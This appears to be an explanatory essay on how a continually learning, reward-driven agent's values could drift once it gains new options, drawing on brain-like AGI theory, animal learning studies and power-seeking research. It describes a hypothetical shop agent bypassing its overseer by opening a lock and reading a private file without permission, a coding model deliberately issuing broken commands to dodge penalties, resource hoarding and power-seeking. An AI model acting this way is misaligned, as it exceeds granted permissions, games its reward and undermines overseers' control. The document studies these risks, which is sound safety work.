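# How the values of a continually learning, reward-driven agent may change when its options expand

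## What kind of agent is meant, and what changes when it leaves its training world?

A brain-like agent is a hypothetical artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to do the full range of human intellectual work, that would learn by methods like those of the human brain. Its makers would build in a rule that rewards some things and penalises others, and from long experience of those rewards and penalties it would learn what to want and what to avoid. They would probably train it first in a restricted, often simulated environment, called a training world. Once at work outside it, the agent could do things it had never been able to do, such as earn and spend money, act where nobody is watching, and perhaps reach the machinery that issues its reward. Because it would keep learning, what it wants could also change. Nobody has built such an agent, so claims about its behaviour rest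 on argument, models, or evidence from other learners, including people.

### How the agent decides

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a number called reward, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that raised it. The brain-like agent has a reward function, a value function and a world model. The reward function is the fixed rule that issues the reward, like the innate human drives that make pain bad and make food good when one is hungry. The value function is a learned estimate of how good a situation or plan is, which is corrected by the reward that follows. The world model is a learned picture of what exists and what follows from what. Engineers call this design actor-critic, model-based reinforcement learning. An actor proposes plans, the world model predicts where they lead, and the value function, which is the critic, scores them.

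Suppose the agent runs a simulated shop and earns reward when customers leave satisfied. The actor proposes ordering umbrellas. The world model predicts that it will rain on Thursday and customers will come in wet, the value function gives that outcome a high score, and the agent places the order. If the score had been low, the agent would have dropped the plan and thought of another. After Thursday, the value function's estimate shifts slightly towards the reward the agent actually received.

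In that sequence, the agent chose what to do using its value function, which holds its learned values, meaning whatever it has come to want or avoid. The reward function only scored the outcome afterwards. The agent's wants can therefore change while the reward function's code stays exactly the same, because new surroundings can supply the same kinds of reward in a different pattern.

Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, set out this design in *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022), a series of essays. He argues that the human brain runs a version of it that nobody has yet invented in software. The third essay, *Two subsystems* (revised 2026), divides the brain into a Learning Subsystem and a Steering Subsystem. The Learning Subsystem takes up more than 90% of the brain, including the cortex and the striatum, and contains the world model and the value function. Its outputs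 start as noise and become useful through experience. The Steering Subsystem, which is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, follows genetically specified rules and sends out the reward signals. In Byrnes's account, squirrels and people have roughly similar learning machinery but want different things because a squirrel's brainstem rewards burying nuts, while a person's rewards social status, among other things. He admits that this example is oversimplified. His more general point is that the Steering Subsystem contains no concept of debt or popularity, so a wish to get out of debt must come from innate drives interacting with learned concepts.

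This is one researcher's synthesis, and it is contested. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* (2026), Byrnes says that researchers such as the computational neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly would accept most of it, but that most evolutionary psychologists, such as Steven Pinker and Leda Cosmides, would reject it because they hold that evolution built specialised abilities into the cortex. Adam Marblestone, a sympathetic researcher writing in the magazine Asterisk, calls the theory "far from validated in its details". He also points to a 2023 study of the mouse brain that found a disproportionate share of its cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, where one would expect to find complicated innate instructions if Byrnes were right. This finding is suggestive, but it could also be consistent with other theories.

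The dispute matters less for the machine than for the brain, because a developer could build an agent on this plan whether or not the brain follows it. But the dispute does affect the use of people as evidence. If the human cortex comes with a good deal of specific content, human values may have supports that the machine would lack. Marblestone also raises the possibility that the question never becomes practical. If large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, turn out to be enough for general intelligence, Byrnes's picture would have little relevance to AI safety.

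The makers of a brain-like agent would decide what it cares about, at least at first, by writing its reward function. Byrnes expects them to include a curiosity drive, since he doubts that the agent would learn much without one early on, and then whatever suits their purpose, such as a drive to invent a better solar cell. He does not expect them to include social drives like sympathy or guilt by default. He argues that intelligence evidently doesn't require the usual social instincts, since some sociopaths function very well without them, and that nobody yet knows how to write these instincts as code. He also argues that kindness would not develop on its own, giving the example of MuZero, a game-playing program that learns from reward and would make random moves forever if its reward were always zero.

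### Why release does not end the learning

Continual learning goes on throughout use, and training never ends. People learn this way. A new employee who finds out that the Tuesday delivery always comes late learns it with the same brain, and in the same way, as she learned things at school. Similarly, if a brain-like agent left its training world, only its surroundings would change. The process that shaped its value function in the simulated shop would keep shaping it in a real one, where real customers and real money would supply the reward.

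Today's language models mostly work differently. Developers adjust a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, during training and then freeze them. As Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains, telling a chatbot that it did a good job does not change its weights. The model picks up information during a task through its context, the text it is processing, or through notes that software stores and feeds back to it later. *Learning on the Job* (2026) describes an agent with frozen weights and an external memory that learned to solve 22 of 84 tasks it had previously failed, using only feedback on its work.

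Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, compared the two routes directly. They gave a mid-sized open model 109 tasks from four environments, including a code repository and a database, and scored it on each task before it could learn from that task. Without any memory of earlier tasks, it succeeded 28.8% of the time. Keeping its past attempts in context raised that to 49.4%, and also updating its weights with reinforcement learning as it went raised it to 51.6%. So nearly all the gain came from keeping past attempts in context, which leaves the weights unchanged, at least for one model learning to use unfamiliar software. The experiment measured task success and has no direct bearing on values.

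People disagree about whether this arrangement will last. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that the learning will eventually have to go back into the weights. Nobody would need to update the weights if a model's context could hold six months of experience in a job, but he thinks this approach won't scale. Transformer reports that Sholto Douglas, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, expected a satisfying solution to continual learning in 2026. In mid-November 2026, Mirtaheri and colleagues still described reinforcement learning as something developers mainly apply before deployment, with some recent exceptions.

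The best-documented commercial exception is Cursor's coding model, Composer. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how Cursor turns users' reactions into reward, retrains the weights and issues a new version as often as every five hours. This is closer to continual learning than most products on the market, but each version is a fixed model that Cursor tests before release and can hold back. Liu (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, reports that an open model edited its own weights and became 6.6 percentage points more accurate on mathematics problems it had not seen. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) notes that the work had not been peer-reviewed, that the newspaper found no independent replication, and that every session started again from the original weights, so the changes did not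 accumulate.

A frozen model with a notebook can behave very differently after a month at work, but erasing the notebook restores the original model. A brain-like agent could be restored only if somebody had kept an earlier copy. Continual change also undermines a good deal of current safety practice. Stephanie Chan, in the slides of her 2026 talk *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, points out that developers test a model before release on the assumption that it will stay the same. If it keeps changing, the results apply to an earlier version, and the tests cost too much to repeat constantly. Her evidence that this is already a problem comes from language models, in which further training, even on harmless material, can weaken safety training.

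### What the agent can do, and how that grows

An agent's option set is the set of actions that it can in fact carry out and knows it can. That takes three things at once. Write *P* for the actions the world permits, *S* for those the agent has the skill to perform, and *K* for those it knows are open to it. The option set *O* is where they overlap:

*O* = *P* ∩ *S* ∩ *K*

It helps to count an agent's actions by their effects. A program that types commands can type exactly the same characters in a simulation and on a real network, so counting keystrokes would show no change when it leaves the simulation. But those keystrokes can pay a supplier or delete somebody's records only on the real network.

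An agent's options can grow because its circumstances change, as when its owner gives it a bank account or it moves from a simulation with no internet to an office that has it. They can also grow because the agent becomes more capable. After a year of writing to customers, it may be able to talk people into things it couldn't have before, even though no rule has changed. Finally, the agent can discover an option it already had. For example, it may notice that the system that records its actions has never covered a particular program.

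Composer provides an example of something close to discovery, though in a very different sort of system. Jackson and colleagues report that their training process used to discard any example in which the model issued an invalid command. The model learned to issue broken commands on purpose when it was likely to fail at a task, because doing so avoided a negative reward. It could produce broken commands from the start, but it learned to use them to avoid the penalty only through reward. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken commands as failures. The episode doesn't show whether anything inside the model represented the trick as an option.

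These kinds of growth can happen at different times. An agent can be given permission in an afternoon, while skill and discovery may take months and can begin inside the training world. The agent can't plan an action it doesn't know about, so unless it takes that action by accident, it gets no reward from it and its learned values about that action don't change. An uneventful first month outside the training world is therefore weak evidence about how the agent will respond to options it hasn't yet found.

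Other people may be the largest thing missing from a training world. Jackson and colleagues found it much easier to simulate the computer that Composer works on than the person using it, which is one reason they train on real users. If the same holds for a brain-like agent, its training would prepare it worst for options that involve people, such as hiring them, persuading them, or working out when they are not paying attention.

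### Three changes that look alike

When an agent starts behaving differently outside its training world, its values often haven't changed. Suppose three colleagues get the same pay rise, and within a few months all of them have switched from taking the bus to work to taking taxis.

Ana always hated waiting in the rain, and now she can afford not to. Her values haven't changed, but she has a new way to act on them. Ben has misread the new timetable and believes it will make him late. He still wants to be at his desk by nine, and only his beliefs about consequences have changed. Some of what Carla wants has changed. A year ago she had no strong feelings about buses, but she took taxis because they were easy, got used to them, and now finds it faintly humiliating to share a seat with strangers.

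Counting taxi rides would not distinguish these three changes, but in a brain-like agent they would occur in different places. Ana's corresponds to a larger option set with an unchanged value function, Ben's to an altered world model, and Carla's to an altered value function. Only Carla's is value drift, a lasting change in learned values.

We can tell them apart by removing the new options, restoring the old beliefs, and checking whether the old choices return. If the pay rise is cancelled and everyone sees the correct timetable, Ana and Ben go back to the bus, but Carla walks or skips lunch to pay for a taxi. The test needs both steps. If the pay rise were cancelled but nobody corrected Ben about the timetable, he might start cycling, and an observer would think he had changed in the same way as Carla.

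Before the agent leaves the training world, its developers would record its choices in a set of ordinary situations. After it has spent some time outside, they would withdraw the new options, make sure the agent knows they are gone, correct any false beliefs it has picked up, and present the same situations again. If its beliefs have become more accurate, restoring the old ones means getting it to act as though they were true, which is harder. Nobody has run this procedure on a brain-like agent, and for now it serves mainly to define "changed values".

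Continual learning makes it hard to choose when to test the agent's values. After a few weeks back on the bus, Carla might stop minding, but that would be a second change in her values, not a sign that the first never happened. If the agent is tested immediately, its value function may still give a high score to an action it valued only because of a belief it has just given up, much as Ben might reach for his phone to call a taxi the morning after somebody corrects him. Because the agent is software, the developers could do something they couldn't do with a person: copy it, stop the copy from learning, and give the copy time to think through the consequences before it chooses. If a preference survives this test, there is more reason to call it a value.

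The test would still miss some drift. If the agent has developed a taste that only the new options can satisfy, it may be unable to act on that taste once they are gone, so its old choices return even though the taste remains. Wanting the options back wouldn't reveal the drift either, because an agent whose values hadn't changed could want them back too, just as Ana would like her pay rise back. An agent can also behave badly outside its training world without any drift. If nothing in its original values counted against theft, it might start stealing when it became able to and stop when it no longer could, and the test would correctly show that its values had never changed.

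## How can a new option change what the agent values?

Suppose the agent that ran a simulated shop now runs a real one. In training, it could get goods out of the warehouse only by asking a human overseer, who checked each request. The real warehouse has an electronic lock that the agent's login happens to open, so the agent can now take the goods directly.

Before this option can alter the agent's values, the agent has to notice that its login works and decide, using the values it already has, to try the option. The reward that follows shifts its estimate of the action's value, and the change spreads to whatever the agent represents as similar.

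### The arithmetic of one new action

The simplest version of the update is a standard rule in reinforcement learning:

*V* ← *V* + α(*r* − *V*)

*V* is the current estimate of an action's value, and *r* is the reward that followed the action. The part in brackets is the error, or how much better or worse the reward was than the agent expected. The learning rate, α, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the error each experience corrects. If α is 0.1, the estimate moves a tenth of the way toward the reward.

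Suppose the agent's estimate for asking the overseer has settled at 6, because asking usually works but takes time, and customers dislike waiting. Taking the goods directly brings a reward of 10, because customers get their orders the same day and the overseer, who doesn't know about the login, never objects. The agent's estimate for taking starts at 0 and rises to 1 after the first try, 1.9 after the second and 2.71 after the third. After *n* tries, it is 10(1 − 0.9ⁿ). It is still below the estimate for asking after eight tries, at 5.70, but exceeds it after the ninth, at 6.13.

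An agent that always picked the action with the highest value would never make those nine tries, because it values asking at 6 and taking at 0. Engineers therefore usually make a learning program explore, which means sometimes choosing an action that doesn't look best. If this agent tries taking once in every 50 decisions, on average, it will need about 450 decisions to reach the ninth try. Until then, an observer would see it take goods about 2% of the time, and soon afterwards it would take them almost always. Because the estimated value of taking rises steadily while the behaviour changes abruptly, someone who watched only the behaviour would get little warning.

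Suppose that taking starts at −4 because it resembles things the agent was reprimanded for in the training world, such as changing prices without permission. An agent that always picks the option with the highest value never tries taking, so it never finds out that the −4 is wrong. If something does make the agent try it, the low start makes little difference, and taking overtakes asking on the twelfth try instead of the ninth.

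A low start matters more when the agent explores promising actions more often than unpromising ones. Under a common rule that engineers call softmax, the chance of choosing the new action over asking is

1 / (1 + exp((6 − *V*)/*T*))

where exp is the exponential function and *T* sets how adventurous the agent is. With *T* at 2, the agent picks the new action 4.7% of the time when its value is 0, and 0.7% of the time when its value is −4. A bad first impression protects the old behaviour mainly by making the agent less likely to gather evidence against it. An agent that understood this could also avoid the experience on purpose.

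### What planning changes

A brain-like agent has a world model, so it may not need nine tries. It can predict that the login will open the lock, the goods will come out, and customers will be happy by evening. If its value function already scores that outcome at 10 and subtracts nothing for the method, the agent takes the goods the first time it thinks of the plan. If the value function subtracts 5 points for acting without permission, the plan scores 5 and the agent asks for permission. If it subtracts only 3, the plan scores 7 and the agent takes the goods.

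The agent therefore makes its first choice using values it already had, as with Ana's first taxi, and any change in those values comes afterwards. If the agent scored a plan at 7 and received a reward of 10, the error is 3, so with a learning rate α of 0.1 it scores the plan at 7.3 next time. Planning speeds up this learning because the agent collects the experience deliberately and often, instead of waiting to get it through a random choice.

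In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes describes two learning algorithms that run all the time. One learns about the world from the senses and finds good plans. The other uses the reward function to update desires. When somebody tells him that Kampala is the capital of Uganda, it changes his world model but not his desires. When he tries a new activity and finds it very pleasant, he gains a new desire. As with Ben and the timetable, a new belief can change decisions without changing desires, so learning that the login opens the lock could change what the agent does overnight.

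Planning has a limit, though, because the value function is learned only from past reward. If a new option leads to something the agent has never experienced, the agent could predict the outcome in detail and still badly misjudge how rewarding it will be.

### What rats have to taste for themselves

Byrnes's essay *incentive learning vs dead sea salt experiment* describes a version of this limit in rats, from an experiment by the psychologists Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine. Hungry rats learned that pressing a lever brought sugar water and that pulling a chain brought food pellets. The experimenters then made the rats thirsty and disconnected both devices. The lever was the sensible choice for a thirsty rat, but the rats pressed it no more often than they pulled the chain. Other rats, which had drunk the sugar water while thirsty before the training began, pressed the lever much more.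 The first group knew that the lever brought sugar water, but they hadn't learned how good sugar water is to a thirsty rat.

This is incentive learning, in which an animal learns by direct experience what an outcome is worth to it in its present state. *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward* (Burton and Balleine, 2022) lists many similar results. For example, rats that learned to press a lever for food while hungry don't press less when full until they have eaten that food while full. The same holds when drugs change an animal's state, and when the reward is warmth or sex.

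These experiments are only indirect evidence about new options, because they changed what the animals needed, whereas the warehouse changes what the agent can do. But in both cases, a learner can predict an outcome correctly and still act on a wrong estimate of its value until it experiences the outcome.

Some actions need this experience more than others. In *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005) trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, a lever press and a chain pull, to earn sugar solution. They then injected the rats with lithium chloride, which made them ill. Half were injected straight after the session and half six hours later, too late for the illness to put them off the sugar. In a test without sugar the next day, the rats injected straight away did less of the second action,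 the one just before the reward, than the other rats did. Both groups did the first action equally often.

In a second experiment, 16 new rats all got the injection straight away. Half of them then tasted the sugar again, with the lever and chain removed, while the others got water. The rats that tasted the sugar again cut back on the first action too. So the action next to the reward changed at once, but the earlier action changed only after the rats had found out that they now disliked the sugar.

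The finding helped settle a disagreement. The psychologist Robert Rescorla had found that rats changed their behaviour without tasting the food again, which seemed to contradict the idea. But his rats could reach the food without pushing open a panel, unlike the rats in the earlier experiments, so pressing the lever was one step closer to the reward.

Dickinson had a similar experience. On holiday in Sicily, he ate watermelon in the afternoon, drank too much wine and was sick that evening. The next morning he went out to find more watermelon, and felt ill only when he got close to the stalls.

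Sometimes no experience is necessary. Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge taught rats to dread a small stick that came out of the wall just before a spray of extremely salty water hit their mouths. The rats had never been short of salt. The experimenters then injected them with chemicals that cause a strong craving for salt, and the rats almost immediately ran to the stick and gnawed it.

Byrnes suggests that innate circuits reacted to the rats' expectation of salt, which was strong because the salt was seconds away, and that sugar water several steps beyond a lever press did not produce a strong enough expectation. He also allows for a more ordinary explanation, that the rats had been slightly short of salt at some point and remembered that salty food was good then. If his main guess is right, whether an agent needs to experience an outcome before its values change would depend partly on its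 design. If its reward function responded to its predictions as well as to events, some of its values could change before it had experienced the outcome.

### When habits carry on regardless

With enough practice, an agent can come to value an action itself. Byrnes gives the example of walking to a shelf to get sweets. At first, the thought of the sweets makes the walk worthwhile. After many trips, the thought of walking to the shelf has a positive value of its own, and he may find himself halfway there without having thought of sweets. If he stopped liking sweets, he might still walk to the shelf. Similarly, an agent that had asked the overseer 10,000 times might keep asking without ever considering the lock.

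The standard animal finding, which dates to Adams (1982), is that rats with moderate training stop working for a food that experimenters have spoiled for them, while rats with very long training carry on. *The Differential Effects of the Amount of Training on Sensitivity* (2021) reports a similar result in mice, which pressed less for a spoiled reward only if their training had been short. Keramati and colleagues (2011), in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, modelled the pattern as a trade-off in which habits save the time needed to look ahead but lose some accuracy.

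Long training produces habits less reliably than it once seemed to. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, rats that had pressed a lever for alcohol in at least 100 sessions still pressed less when they had just had some. Habits have been even harder to produce in people. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (2018) reports five failed attempts. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) used a different test, in which responding prevents the reward, and also found no habits, as they report in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*. *The evaluation of devaluation* (2026) reports an experiment with money instead of food, in which the amount of training again made no difference. It suggests that some apparent habits arose because the experimenters hadn't really made people want the reward less.

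The standard test also withholds the reward, so it measures how long the learner keeps repeating an action without any sign that the outcome has got worse. When Balleine and colleagues later let their rats earn the spoiled sugar, the rats that now disliked it quickly did less of both actions. Those rats hadn't had especially long training, so the comparison isn't perfect. But an agent at work would usually see the results of its actions, so a habit of asking might not protect its values for long after it had tried the lock.

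### How one update alters many values

So far each action has had its own number. A brain-like agent could hardly store a separate number for every possible plan, so it would have to score plans by their features. Updating one plan's score then changes the score of every plan that shares those features.

Something like this may explain an awkward result in the rat experiments. When Shipley and Colwill used weaker sugar water, thirsty rats preferred it without having tasted it while thirsty. Dickinson and Balleine got the same result and suggested that the weak solution tasted like plain water, which the rats had drunk when thirsty all their lives, so what they knew about water carried over.

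A small calculation shows how far the spread can go. Suppose the value of an action is the sum of the scores of its features. Getting the goods scores 4, dealing with the overseer scores 2, and acting without permission scores −8. Asking for the goods is worth 6 (4 + 2), and taking them without permission is worth −4 (4 − 8). The agent could also read a private file, whose contents score 3. Asking to read it is worth 5 (3 + 2), and reading it without permission is worth −5 (3 − 8).

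The agent takes the goods once while exploring. It predicted a reward of −4 and got 10, an error of 14. With α at 0.1, the update adds 1.4 to the score of each feature involved. If the agent then keeps both asking and taking, and the rewards stay at 6 for asking and 10 for taking, its scores settle at the numbers in the last column.

| | Before | After taking once | After long practice of both |
|---|---|---|---|
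| *Features* | | | |
| Getting the goods | 4 | 5.4 | 8.67 |
| Dealing with the overseer | 2 | 2 | −2.67 |
| Acting without permission | −8 | −6.6 | 1.33 |
| *Actions* | | | |
| Asking for the goods | 6 | 7.4 | 6 |
| Taking the goods | −4 | −1.2 | 10 |
| Asking to read the file | 5 | 5 | 0.33 |
| Reading the file without permission | −5 | −3.6 | 4.33 |

When each action had its own value, taking came to rank above asking, but the value of asking stayed at 6. If somebody repaired the lock, the agent would go back to asking and value it as much as before.

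With shared features, asking for the goods also ends up at 6, but the agent now values the goods more and mildly dislikes dealing with the overseer, whose behavior hasn't changed. The two scores still have to add up to 6, so dealing with the overseer lost value when getting the goods gained it. The agent would also now rather read the file without permission than ask, although it has never touched the file. Repairing the lock would not undo these changes, because asking for the goods would still give exactly the reward the agent expected, so there would be no error to correct the scores.

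The numbers are invented, and other assumptions would give milder results. If the agent kept getting reprimands for other things it did without permission, that score would stay lower. If it represented the warehouse lock with a separate feature, less of the change would spread to other actions. In a real system, the value function would probably be a neural network that learned its own features, and its developers might not know in advance which actions it treated as similar.

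### Values the agent has stopped using

After a month of taking goods directly, the agent may have stopped asking. If each action has its own number, the number for asking would stay at 6 for years, because an action the agent never takes brings no reward and produces no error.

If the agent does ask and gets nothing, perhaps because the overseer has left the job, the value falls by a tenth each time. It drops from 6 to 5.4 to 4.86, and is about 2.1 after ten such requests. Psychologists call this extinction, and it happens only if the agent keeps asking and getting nothing.

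When options share features, leaving one unused no longer protects its value from change. In the table, the value of asking to read the file fell from 5 to 0.33, although the agent never asked and nobody refused. This is a kind of forgetting, in which learning about one thing overwrites what the agent had learned about another. In a severe form, called catastrophic forgetting, a neural network loses an old skill because it has trained on a new one.

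Extinction is also central to a disagreement in the comments on *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*. One commenter argued that an agent's upbringing would shape it heavily, because a learner comes to expect reward from whatever has tended to precede reward. Byrnes agreed that the training environment matters as well as the reward function, but pointed out that a mouse that associates a smell with cheese will generally unlearn the association quickly if the cheese stops coming. He concluded that the mouse's behaviour depends mostly on its innate rewards and its current environment, rather than on its upbringing. If he is right, values learned in training would mostly last only as long as the outside world kept rewarding them.

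Byrnes accepts that there are exceptions. A person with a strong fear of spiders can meet thousands of harmless ones and stay afraid, because expecting to feel fear produces the fear, which then seems to confirm the expectation. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander calls this a trapped prior. Byrnes strongly believes that such cases are unusual, but this is his interpretation of the evidence on animals and people, and nobody can yet test it on the kind of machine he has in mind.

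### The pull towards the reward function

Byrnes argues more generally that the algorithm that updates an agent's desires makes them match its reward function more and more closely over time, including the parts its makers got wrong. When this goes too far, he calls it over-sculpting.

In the warehouse, the makers wanted an agent that served customers and asked permission, but their reward function counted satisfied customers and reprimands, which is slightly different. The difference had no effect while the agent could get goods only by asking. Once it had the option of opening the lock, every try moved its estimate towards 10, the reward the function gave, rather than towards the reward the makers would have wanted it to give.

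Byrnes's claim is an argument about how this kind of algorithm works. It assumes that the agent explores enough to reach situations in which its present desires and its reward function disagree. The agent that started at −4 and always picked the highest value never reached such a situation, so its desires did not change.

The claim also assumes that the learning rate α doesn't fall too fast. Suppose α starts at 0.1 and shrinks by a fifth after every try. The estimate for taking then starts at 0 and never rises above about 4.02. The agent could take the goods a million times, earn 10 every time, and still rate asking higher. The value function must also be able to distinguish taking from asking, or the agent could only learn an average of the two.

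An obvious fix is to set the learning rate for desires to zero once the agent wants the right things, and Byrnes takes this idea seriously. He thinks the makers could not switch off learning about the world, because the agent would need it to get anything important done. But he thinks an agent could remain very capable with little or no updating of its desires, because planning ahead doesn't require such updates, although learning habits does.

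He still thinks that stopping all updates to the agent's desires at a fixed time is too crude. It would preserve whatever the agent wanted at that moment, and he doubts that an agent reliably learns the desires its makers intended before it learns unintended ones. Goal misgeneralization usually refers to failures where an agent's desires don't update and don't suit a new situation, while specification gaming refers to failures where they update towards a flawed reward function. Stopping all updates reduces the risk of specification gaming but increases the risk of goal misgeneralization.

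Byrnes finds it more promising to stop only some updates, and he suspects that human compassion works this way. He proposes that people learn to recognise and respond to other people's feelings when those people are physically present, and that this part of their learning pauses when they are alone. Somebody who gains at an absent friend's expense therefore doesn't gradually learn that absent friends don't matter. This is a hypothesis about the brain, and commenters on the essay doubted how much it explains. One pointed out that for most of history people lived alongside slaves without objecting, and another thought that the risk of getting caught explains more of people's good behaviour than compassion does. Byrnes largely agreed with the second commenter, and said that he uses human kindness to show that such a design is possible, not that it is common.

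## What happens when the agent can acquire resources?

In the training world, the shop agent could spend its budget only on stock. In the real shop, it has a bank account and its owner lets it reinvest the profits, so it can now also pay for home deliveries or rent another building. A resource is something an agent can hold and later use to get something else, such as money, staff, information or other people's trust. The agent's reward function still counts only satisfied customers and reprimands, so money brings no reward by itself.

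### How money gets its value

The agent comes to value money because money leads to things that bring reward. In temporal-difference learning, a standard method in reinforcement learning, the estimate for one situation moves towards the estimate for the situation that follows:

*V*(*s*) ← *V*(*s*) + α(*r* + γ*V*(*s′*) − *V*(*s*))

Here *s* is the current situation, *s′* is the next one, and *r* is any reward the agent gets on the way. The discount, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later reward count for less.

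Suppose γ is 0.9. In the training world, having money led only to full shelves, which were worth 5, so the value of having money settled at 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. Outside the training world, money can also lead to home deliveries, worth 8, or a new branch, worth 12. The agent can choose the best of these, so the value of having money rises to 0.9 × 12 = 10.8, even though the reward function hasn't changed.

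If the agent has to learn this from experience, with α at 0.1, buying its first branch raises the value of money from 4.5 to 5.13, and ten purchases raise it to 8.60. An agent that plans can raise the value to 10.8 at once if its value function already assigns 12 to a new branch.

The increase also spreads to earlier steps. The value of a meeting that reliably produces a loan rises from 4.05 to 9.72, and the value of the email that gets the meeting rises from 3.65 to 8.75. The agent can therefore come to value things that are several steps away from any customer.

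More options don't always make money more valuable. If the outside world had offered only outcomes worth 5, 3 and 2, the value of money would have stayed at 4.5. But when the best use of money changes from day to day, extra options help on average. If the worth of each outcome is a random number between 0 and 1, a single outcome is worth 1/2 on average, the better of two 2/3, and the best of three 3/4. Money is especially useful here because its holder can see which outcome is best before spending it.

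Whether this counts as value drift depends on how the agent stores the value. Suppose its owner rules out deliveries and new branches and makes sure the agent knows. If the agent works out the value of money by planning, it gets 4.5 again and behaves like Ana, who went back to the bus when her pay rise ended. If it relies on the stored figure of 10.8, it will overvalue money until it corrects the figure through experience.

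### When a means becomes an end

The stored figure does not record why money was valuable, so an agent that relies on it can keep seeking money for a while after money has stopped being useful. Money has become an end rather than a means to the extent that the agent still wants it while knowing it will lead to nothing else.

Animals can learn to work for things that had no value to them before. *Applied behavior analysis and the zoo* recounts that B. F. Skinner paired a clicking sound with food and found that the click alone could then reinforce lever pressing. Psychologists call such a click a conditioned reinforcer. *The amygdala* describes a stricter test. Experimenters first pair a tone with food, then stop giving food and offer the animal two new levers, one that produces the tone and one that does nothing. If the animal learns to press for the tone, the tone has become a conditioned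 reinforcer.

Tokens are closer to money, because the animal holds and exchanges them. In *Preference Transitivity and Symbolic Representation in Capuchin Monkeys (Cebus apella)*, experimenters taught five monkeys to exchange green chips, black plastic tubes and brass hooks for food. Each kind of token could be exchanged for one food, which the monkey liked a lot, moderately or only a little. Each token led to a single outcome, like the budget in the training world.

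These methods establish that a means can acquire learned value, but not that it has become an end, because an animal that presses a lever for a tone may still expect food.

If the resource stops leading to reward, its learned value should fall through extinction, as the value of asking did after the overseer left. If money suddenly bought nothing, its value would drop from 10.8 to 3.77 after ten failed purchases, and below 1 after twenty-three. But an agent that learned only from its own purchases could overvalue money for years while saving for something large, because it would have no failed purchases to learn from.

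In at least one experiment, an artificial learner has treated a means as an end. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) describes an agent that Langosco and colleagues trained to open chests with keys. The agent learned to value collecting keys as well as opening chests, and when it was placed where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. An agent that kept learning could correct this, because the surplus keys would bring no reward.

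Thorstad, a philosopher, doubts that we can learn much about more capable systems from this result. He argues that broader training leaves less room for such mistakes, and that any current language model can explain why ignoring the chests would be a mistake. But a model that can explain a mistake may still make it. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested language-model agents on small grid maps where some keys opened a door on the way to the goal. The agents handled those maps reliably, but when the researchers removed the door, the now-useless key still influenced how they behaved. They may have expected a key to matter, so this is weak evidence that they wanted it for its own sake.

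### When the reward function pays for the means

If the reward function is accurate, an agent that knows what money can buy has little reason to hoard it. Waiting one step before paying for the branch reduces the value of the plan from 10.8 to 9.72. But suppose the makers noticed that money in the account usually comes before satisfied customers, and added a reward of 1.5 for every step the agent holds the money. Holding it forever is worth 1.5 × (0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 13.5, which is more than 10.8, so the agent never opens the branch. Extinction can't fix this, because the agent keeps receiving the reward for as long as it holds the money.

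*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows that even a small amount of such an error can ruin the result. Its example has three states. The first is an ordinary state with a reward of 0, which is hard to leave. The second is a means, with a reward of −1, where the agent can stay indefinitely. The third is the goal, with a large reward *M*, after which the agent returns to the beginning.

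Suppose *M* is 100 and leaving the ordinary state takes 98 steps on average. A full trip takes 100 steps and earns 99, so the best policy averages 0.99 per step. Now let the makers use a slightly wrong reward function:

*r̂* = (1 − β)*r* + β*V**

The true reward is *r*, and *V** is each state's long-run value under the best policy. The number β measures how far the makers have confused the two. If β is 0.05, the agent receives rewards of 0, 3.9 and 99.95 in the three states. The full trip averages 1.04 per step, but staying at the means gives 3.9, so the agent stays there. Its true reward is then −1 per step, the worst possible result. With these numbers, any β above about 0.02 causes this failure. Marklund and colleagues prove that an even smaller β causes it if the goal is valuable enough and the ordinary state is hard enough to leave.

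They expect problems when the agent can reach the rewarding goal only occasionally but can return to an unrewarding means as often as it likes. They also explain how developers could introduce the error by accident. Many developers learn a reward function from people's choices, but people often choose things for what will follow, as when someone who hates vegetables eats them for her health. If people choose between single steps based on what will follow, and the learning method assumes they are choosing for immediate reward, the learned reward function matches the value function up to a constant.

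Something like this happened when Ibarz and colleagues used a learned reward function to train an agent in the video game Montezuma's Revenge. The agent stayed at the top of a ladder instead of going on to fetch the key. But Marklund and colleagues' main theorem covers only their three-state example, and they think their definition of the error is too strict for most real cases.

Their agent has the wrong reward function from the start, so the example doesn't depend on the agent's options growing. In the shop, new options could matter a great deal. If the simulated budget expired every night, the agent could never have held money for long, so a small reward for holding it would have done no harm. The bank account makes hoarding possible, and continual learning would then move the agent's values towards hoarding.

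### What the power-seeking theorems prove

An agent can also seek resources without any change in its values, because resources help with whatever it already wants. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals would find the same means useful. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) gave the idea a mathematical form in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*.

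They measure an agent's power in a situation by how well it could do there on average across many possible reward functions:

POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[*V*\*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)]

E is the average over reward functions. *V*\* is the most reward the agent could expect from *s* onwards, and subtracting *R*(*s*) removes the reward for being in *s* itself. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, a dead end has a POWER of 1/2, and a place from which the agent can settle in either of two states has a POWER of 2/3. These equal the average values of money when it has one or two possible uses.

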